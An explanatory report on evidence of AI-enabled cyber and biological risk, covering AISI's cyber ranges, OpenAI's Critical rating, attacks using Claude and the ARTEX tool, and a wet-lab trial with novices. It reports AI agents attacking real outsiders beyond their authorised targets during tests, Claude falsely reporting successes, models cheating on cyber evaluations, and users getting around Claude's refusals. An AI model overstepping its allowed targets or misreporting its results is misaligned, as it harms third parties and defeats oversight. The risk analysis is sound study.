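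The most serious objection is that slow adoption restrains only people who follow rules. A hospital needs money, staff and approval before it can install a new defence, while a criminal group can try a new model on the day it comes out. If so, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring could widen the gap between attackers and defenders. Lukosiute and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much AI defences will help poorly funded public agencies, infrastructure operators and organisations in developing countries.

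Public adoption also matters less if harm starts inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was small and that the case shows why companies should restrict what their agents can reach. In a related objection, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots for important work without waiting for their institutions to approve. If so, caution would slow AI less than it slowed earlier technologies.

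Whether defences are good enough also depends on how much harm a single failure causes. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and defences stop 99% of them, ten still succeed. Society can tolerate ten successful frauds, but a single engineered virus that spreads could kill millions. The case for relying on defences is therefore much stronger for fraud and propaganda than for biological weapons, although attackers making a biological weapon must obtain materials and do physical work, which gives other people a chance to notice.

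One member of the Delphi panel expected an outcome between the two views, in which attackers and defenders would both have capable AI. Very damaging attacks would still succeed, but societies would get better at recovering from them, as places with frequent earthquakes learn to rebuild.

Loss figures could show who is right if the data were good enough. If capability drives harm, damage should rise as AI gets better at dangerous tasks, and if defences matter more, damage could stay flat. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the available data are too poor to reveal an increase caused by AI. Their range for current cybercrime losses is $900 billion wide, so an extra $100 billion a year could go unnoticed. They suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations hire.

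## Cyberattacks, in tests and in the field

Because the loss figures are so poor, controlled tests provide the clearest evidence about AI and hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. That year the best models completed under 9% of its apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they completed about 50%, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

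### AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks

AISI also calculates an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks, as METR does for software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

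AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and both did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend, partly because, like METR, it was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

The 4.7-month figure is fairly reliable. Leaving out any one model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2. The horizons are less reliable than the trend. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), which makes the horizons too short. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.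 Cheating could have the opposite effect and make the horizons too long, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### A simulated attack with no defenders

Each of these tasks tests one skill, but attacking a company requires combining many. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

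In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that increase could be chance, since 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version never did.

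The Last Ones has no security staff and lacks protective software that many companies use, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but that this test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

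The missing defenders could matter a great deal in an attack with so many steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, an attacker who made no mistakes would get through only 19% of the time. At 1% per step, the attacker would get through 72% of the time. The test does not measure how likely a real company's defenders are to stop an attacker at each step.

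### The hardened range

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has strong protections and no route the designers deliberately left open. A model has to take administrative control of a fictional company's research network. AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

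On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had. The table sets their results beside those from the earlier ranges.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
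| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would complete all 12 of 12 attempts only about 3% of the time.

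GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours reported in several headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The cost may matter more than the time. At $168 per attempt, attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000, and a 1% success rate would give an attacker ten of them for about $17,000 each.

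The test was easier than AISI had intended. A setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. The network's machines had automatic protection, but again there were no staff to respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were also off, as is necessary when testing what a model can do.

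Other features of the test may understate the models' abilities. The models had no human help, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models, but the findings come from an easier network than the one AISI meant to build.

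Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could escape the notice of a capable security team.

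### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The company concluded that Astra met the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, called Critical. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

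According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model broke through a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get full control. Reaching the threshold requires OpenAI to guard against criminals using the model and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development and before release.

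The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about the same model. It found that Astra succeeded in all its network attack simulations, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94%, and in all its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they tested different systems and there is no agreed definition of "hardened". In December AISI's researchers said their results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

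Irregular's most informative result may be that Astra scored about the same as the older model at evading detection, 52% against 51%. An attacker needs this skill against any company that watches its network, but Zero Energy could hardly measure it because it had no security staff. The jump from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it may therefore overstate how much more dangerous Astra is to a well-run organisation.

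The threshold describes what a model can do with its safeguards off. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Whether Astra harms anyone therefore depends on how well those protections work, which neither the range nor the rating measures.

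### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks are harder to study than tests because most public accounts come from someone who saw only part of the attack. A bank can find out which records an attacker took, but not what the attacker typed into an AI model. The AI company can read that conversation but may not know what happened to the bank.

Anthropic published the best-known account in November 2025. It said that a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The percentage measures the amount of work, and a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps. Claude's reports also included some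 successes it had not achieved, so the group could not simply trust them. Outsiders could not check most of this account because the evidence was in Anthropic's records.

The Israeli security company Gambit Security reported in February 2026 that an unidentified person had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies, finding weaknesses, writing code and stealing a large quantity of government data. A person directed Claude throughout. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. The misuse of Claude is better established than the damage, because more than one organisation saw Claude's part in the attack, while some of the authorities named in the report said they had found no breach.

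In September 2026 Anthropic reported that another group had targeted about 50 organisations. That figure, like the 30 in the first report, includes every organisation attacked, whether or not the attackers broke in.

In the attacks on South Korean financial firms in early October 2026, the victims have described their losses in detail but AI's role is uncertain, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's cases. The table uses figures from Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

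| Firm | People or records exposed | Time taken to detect the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 customers | – |
| Shinhan Bank | 25,727 customers | 15 hours 26 minutes |
| Welcome Savings Bank | Up to 2,200 corporate customer records | – |
| Hyundai Capital | Some of its 146 mortgage loan agents | – |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 customers | 67 hours 41 minutes |
| Hana Bank | 89 customers | 41 hours 44 minutes |
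| BNK Busan Bank | 11 outsourced developers | – |

Two firms account for about 96% of the total. The attackers targeted less protected systems, such as a service for loan brokers, and did not reach the banks' core systems. Two more large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, reported attempts but no leaks. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly $92 million on information security the year before, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The head of the financial regulator said there was no sign that the attackers had taken data they could use directly to make payments, though criminals could use the stolen records to make later fraud more convincing.

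The evidence of AI use was that investigators found signs of ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing, on a server they believe the attackers used. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. One official called ARTEX's use "highly likely", but authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, and no one had identified the attackers, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. ARTEX's instructions are in Chinese, but anyone could download it, so the language does not show that the attackers are Chinese.

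The Wall Street Journal called the breaches one of the first AI-powered intrusions into the global financial system, according to NDTV Profit's *Hackers Turn To Chinese AI Agent To Target South Korea's Biggest Banks*. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, argued that people would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. But the speed of the attacks is weak evidence of AI's role on its own. Nobody outside the group knows how long it prepared or how many people took part, and criminals automated parts of their work long before they had AI agents.

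### ARTEX and the FBI's warning

The case for AI's involvement became stronger on 13 November, when the FBI listed the Korean thefts among attacks by people using ARTEX. The FBI's notice is also clearer than the Korean reports about what the person does and what the tool does. A person gives ARTEX instructions, and the tool breaks them into tasks for several AI agents, which look for weak points and possible ways in. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and relies on models from other companies.

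ARTEX's creator released it publicly in July, and criminals were using it by August. According to the FBI, some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). The creator took the original down in October, saying it was meant only for authorised tests, but copies remain in use.

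The three large Korean banks each took much longer than three hours to notice their breaches, so AI's speed made little difference to whether they noticed in time. An attacker who needed 12 hours would also have finished before Shinhan detected anything, and one who needed two and a half days would have finished before KB Kookmin did. Speed matters more against organisations that detect an intrusion within an hour or two.

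The most widely quoted number from the FBI's notice is the more than 2,250 customers whom attackers targeted through a compromised backup service from the software company ConnectWise. The FBI described attempted sign-ins, as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), while Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attackers had gained access to these customers. Nobody has said how many attempts succeeded.

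Amazon's decoy systems, set up to attract attackers, recorded the activity of AI agents for about a month from 3 October. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and could not verify the successes the agents reported elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Claude had falsely reported successes in the espionage campaign, so an agent's report of a break-in is poor evidence that one occurred.

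The most disruptive recent attack was on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. On the fifth day, millions of people who receive benefits still couldn't use many of its online services, TRT Haber reported. As of 1 December, the British government had not said who was responsible. The press describes this attack and separate ones on the Canadian government and the European Commission as AI-assisted, but does not explain what AI contributed.

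### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In some intrusions in 2026, nobody had told the AI to attack the victim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. In October, NDTV Profit reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in a security test.

AISI had a similar incident later in July, while comparing two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 19 instances, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the instructions had named the networks the agents were allowed to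 attack.

It is unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. The agents had also been told to hack something and were running without their usual safeguards, so their behaviour does not show that a model doing office work would attack strangers. It does show that telling an agent what to attack does not reliably keep it from attacking other targets. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

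Newer models may need stronger barriers. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did, though only in simulations. This danger differs from criminal use of AI because a model could attack outsiders while its own developer is testing it, even if criminals have no access to it.

### Attack against defence

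AI that finds software flaws quickly helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as they have a working attack, but a defender has to repair it, test the repair and get it to everyone who uses the software. Suppose a hospital takes 15 days to install repairs. An attacker who needs 20 days to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack arrives too late. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 14 days, even if AI also helped the software's maker find the flaw. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days.

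The attacker's advantage could be temporary, though, because each repair removes a flaw for good. A program might start with 100 serious flaws. If its developers add ten more each year in new code, then use AI to help fix half of the total, the program will have 55 flaws after one year, about 33 after two and about 21 after three. Attackers with equally good AI would have the most to gain at the start. After that, the defenders would be ahead, provided they kept using AI on their new code.

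Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI to find flaws first. Their argument is strongest for software like this, which somebody maintains, and weak for an old hospital system whose maker has gone out of business. AI can still find flaws in that system, but nobody will fix them, so the attacker keeps the advantage until the hospital replaces it. The NCSC advises owners to take such systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them.

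The evidence that defenders have benefited so far is encouraging but limited. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and its engineers have used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their research platform. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, but also cites sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The money spent and flaws found don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. A long list of flaws may even help attackers if it becomes public before most users have installed the repairs.

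Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because models can't easily distinguish their requests from criminals'. Many defenders found that frontier models often refused to help, and in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Criminals can avoid refusals by choosing another model. The FBI found that the ARTEX users it studied mostly relied on cheap Chinese models that showed no sign of refusing.

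Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also limit how long defenders can benefit from having the best AI first. Recent ones do about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Haigh, assuming a lag of four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, defenders have only months to find and fix the flaws such a model would find.

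Known losses are still far below what the test results might suggest. The Korean thefts exposed the data of about 68,000 people, but no unauthorised payments were reported in the first week. AISI knows of no harm from its own incident. The outage at the Department for Work and Pensions affected many more people, but its cost is not yet known. The known losses from these incidents are nowhere near the $100 billion a year that could go unnoticed within GovAI's range for global cybercrime losses.

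One possible explanation is that criminals have so far mostly used weaker models than the ones AISI tests, against targets that older methods could also have reached. Another is that the losses come later. If someone uses a stolen loan record to trick the borrower months after the theft, the borrower's bank will probably record the loss as telephone fraud, and it may never appear in a count of AI-assisted attacks.

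## Biological weapons, in tests, a laboratory trial and expert estimates

Researchers can let a model carry out a full cyberattack on a simulated network, but they can't let anyone build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps. Instead, they give models questions about laboratory work, watch beginners attempt harmless versions of the tasks, or ask experts how much more likely AI makes an epidemic. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing studies as at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods.

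### Question tests

SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the widely used Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions describe problems with virology experiments, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. Scientists mostly learn this skill from experience rather than textbooks.

About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

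| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Latest models on their own, as of May 2026 | 55–61% |

The latest models do about as well as teams of top virologists. Researchers at Scale AI tested novices who had help from AI models. The novices beat the average expert but scored about half as much as the latest models did alone. Some of that gap may exist because the novices used older models. They may also have asked for the wrong help or failed to recognise good answers.

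The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a newer test about organisms that infect people. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. The developer of the top-scoring model published the report. It also tested Beam on the VCT, but only on the 107 questions without images. The report says the full VCT has 279 questions, while Hindustan Times says it has 322, so scores from different reports may not cover the same questions.

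Many questions in biology tests are now too easy to show which model is better. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk.

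Models do worse when they have to choose the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, but withheld the laboratory's choices. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which the company behind the test had based on those choices. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An expert could give such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to an expert.

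Real laboratory data are also messier than most test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because existing tests mostly use charts and images chosen for scientific papers (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*).

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Their organisation, the non-profit Active Site, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many had some scientific education.

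The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All the participants had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. They then worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

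The tasks imitated the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus common in gene therapy research. To complete the core tasks, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
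| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. That evidence is weaker than it seems because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks. If AI had made no difference to any of them, and the results were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

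Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

The main result depends on nine people. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, AI could have lowered it to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

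Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, here a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need around 630 participants, four times as many as took part.

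The researchers combined the results of all five tasks (the three core tasks, a basic exercise in measuring liquids and a final measurement) in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all.

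They ran this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less reliable than a planned one, though several other models gave similar overall estimates. The gain also doesn't simply multiply across tasks. The same model's estimate of the gain for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas three successive gains of 1.42 would almost triple the chance of finishing.

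People with AI did get further before they stopped. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Some might have succeeded if they had had more than eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that AI did not have a large effect, but calls for a bigger sample to measure any effect more precisely.

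It is therefore wrong to cite 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that AI is useless to a would-be bioterrorist, or to cite 1.4 as a measured uplift. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, since they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and a real attacker might work for much longer than 156 hours.

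### What newer models change

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, suggests that both the novices' clumsiness and the models' mistakes held the novices back. It examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any physical work. AI should be good at this, because it requires only information and a computer.

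Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their final attempt, according to the notebooks. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, so a lack of practical skill seemed to explain most of the failures. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right.

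If the other 31 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have finished, doubling the total. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who choose badly may also be worse at the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those participants would have done.

They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models. Novices might still fail, because good advice on one step doesn't get them through the others. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

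*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the trial's results came out. Beforehand, their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Afterwards, they expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They gave these answers before SecureBio and RAND published their analysis, which gives reason to expect somewhat higher success rates.

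### The dispute over hands-on skill

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. They expected 30% of the novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. This may be chance, since only 17 virologists took part, but experts may also forget how hard their work was when they started.

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that are hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this limits what AI can add. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately takes some students more than 50 attempts. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, so if people fail for lack of skill rather than information, a better source of information won't help them much.

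In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply on behalf of SecureBio that the idea of such a barrier treats very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can recognise common failures within months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They argue that causing harm may require only the basic skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection.

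Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that US universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms, as evidence that these skills are common. The figures show that very many people already have the skills and that tacit knowledge is no barrier to them. But these people had teachers, equipment and often years to learn, so an isolated novice might not be able to do the same.

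Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells supposedly requires a practised eye and hand, yet more than half the internet group succeeded without a teacher. Very few people completed all three core tasks. Olvera's argument therefore applies better to the whole project than to the individual skills, although the SecureBio–RAND analysis shows that bad advice caused some of the failures.

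Two RAND researchers also tested commercially available models directly and showed in December 2025 that the models could help with an especially tricky stage of assembling a virus's genetic material, Hindustan Times reports. In the same article, Michael Imperiale, a retired professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, cautions that producing a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

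More hands-on studies could narrow this disagreement. The only other ones Hong and colleagues found were pilots with ten or fewer participants and studies of short tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes one small pilot, proposes the term "real uplift" for a gain in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory, as opposed to a gain in knowledge.

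### Known cases

Trials with novices also provide little evidence about experienced scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Some users looked for ways around the restrictions after Claude refused, and one case involved a dangerous bird flu virus, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines, so the conversations alone aren't enough to establish what the scientists intended.

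Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise rather than replacing it. Digi24 reports that experts see a more immediate risk in the use of AI by organisations that have their own laboratories and researchers. If they are right, even a much larger trial with novices would not measure the main risk.

The clearest case involving suspected terrorists is an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025. They suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to find information about ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped the suspects. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so it could not cause an epidemic.

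There is no public evidence that an AI agent acting on its own has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The table shows the median expert's answers.

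| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a risk of 1.5% a year to about 14%. But the estimates are rough. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus should be far more dangerous than a high test score, yet the experts estimated a slightly lower risk for it.

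Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top team's test score until after 2030. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Most of the experts' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and forecasters have made similar errors about other AI tests.

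Later forecasts don't support a current risk of 1.5% a year. Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters after o3 had reached the threshold, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths, which should have raised the figure slightly. The two surveys had different respondents, and some of the later group may not have known about o3's result. The experts in the first survey may also have imagined that an AI with such a high score would be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

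Before the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial, the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median would be 0.7%. The risk estimates include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

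*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers only attacks by individuals. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra ten in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of how much it helps with the operational side of an attack.

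The report estimates that that increase would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill around two million people. Almost every year would have no such deaths. The 2025 trial found no sign of a ten-point gain, even on easier tasks, but it couldn't quite exclude one because its interval includes a success rate of about 17% with AI.

### The developers' thresholds

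AI companies have acted without waiting for a clear trial result. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could do this, and adopted the rating as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out such help, and that scores on tests like the VCT influenced the companies' decisions.

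In September 2026, Anthropic found that its models had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background. The models had not reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The CB-1 finding is a stronger conclusion than OpenAI's precautionary rating.

The trial's results don't contradict either company. Although the trial included models from the same summer as OpenAI's rating, it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Waiting for a statistically significant result would have meant releasing several more generations of models before anyone knew whether they raised those odds.

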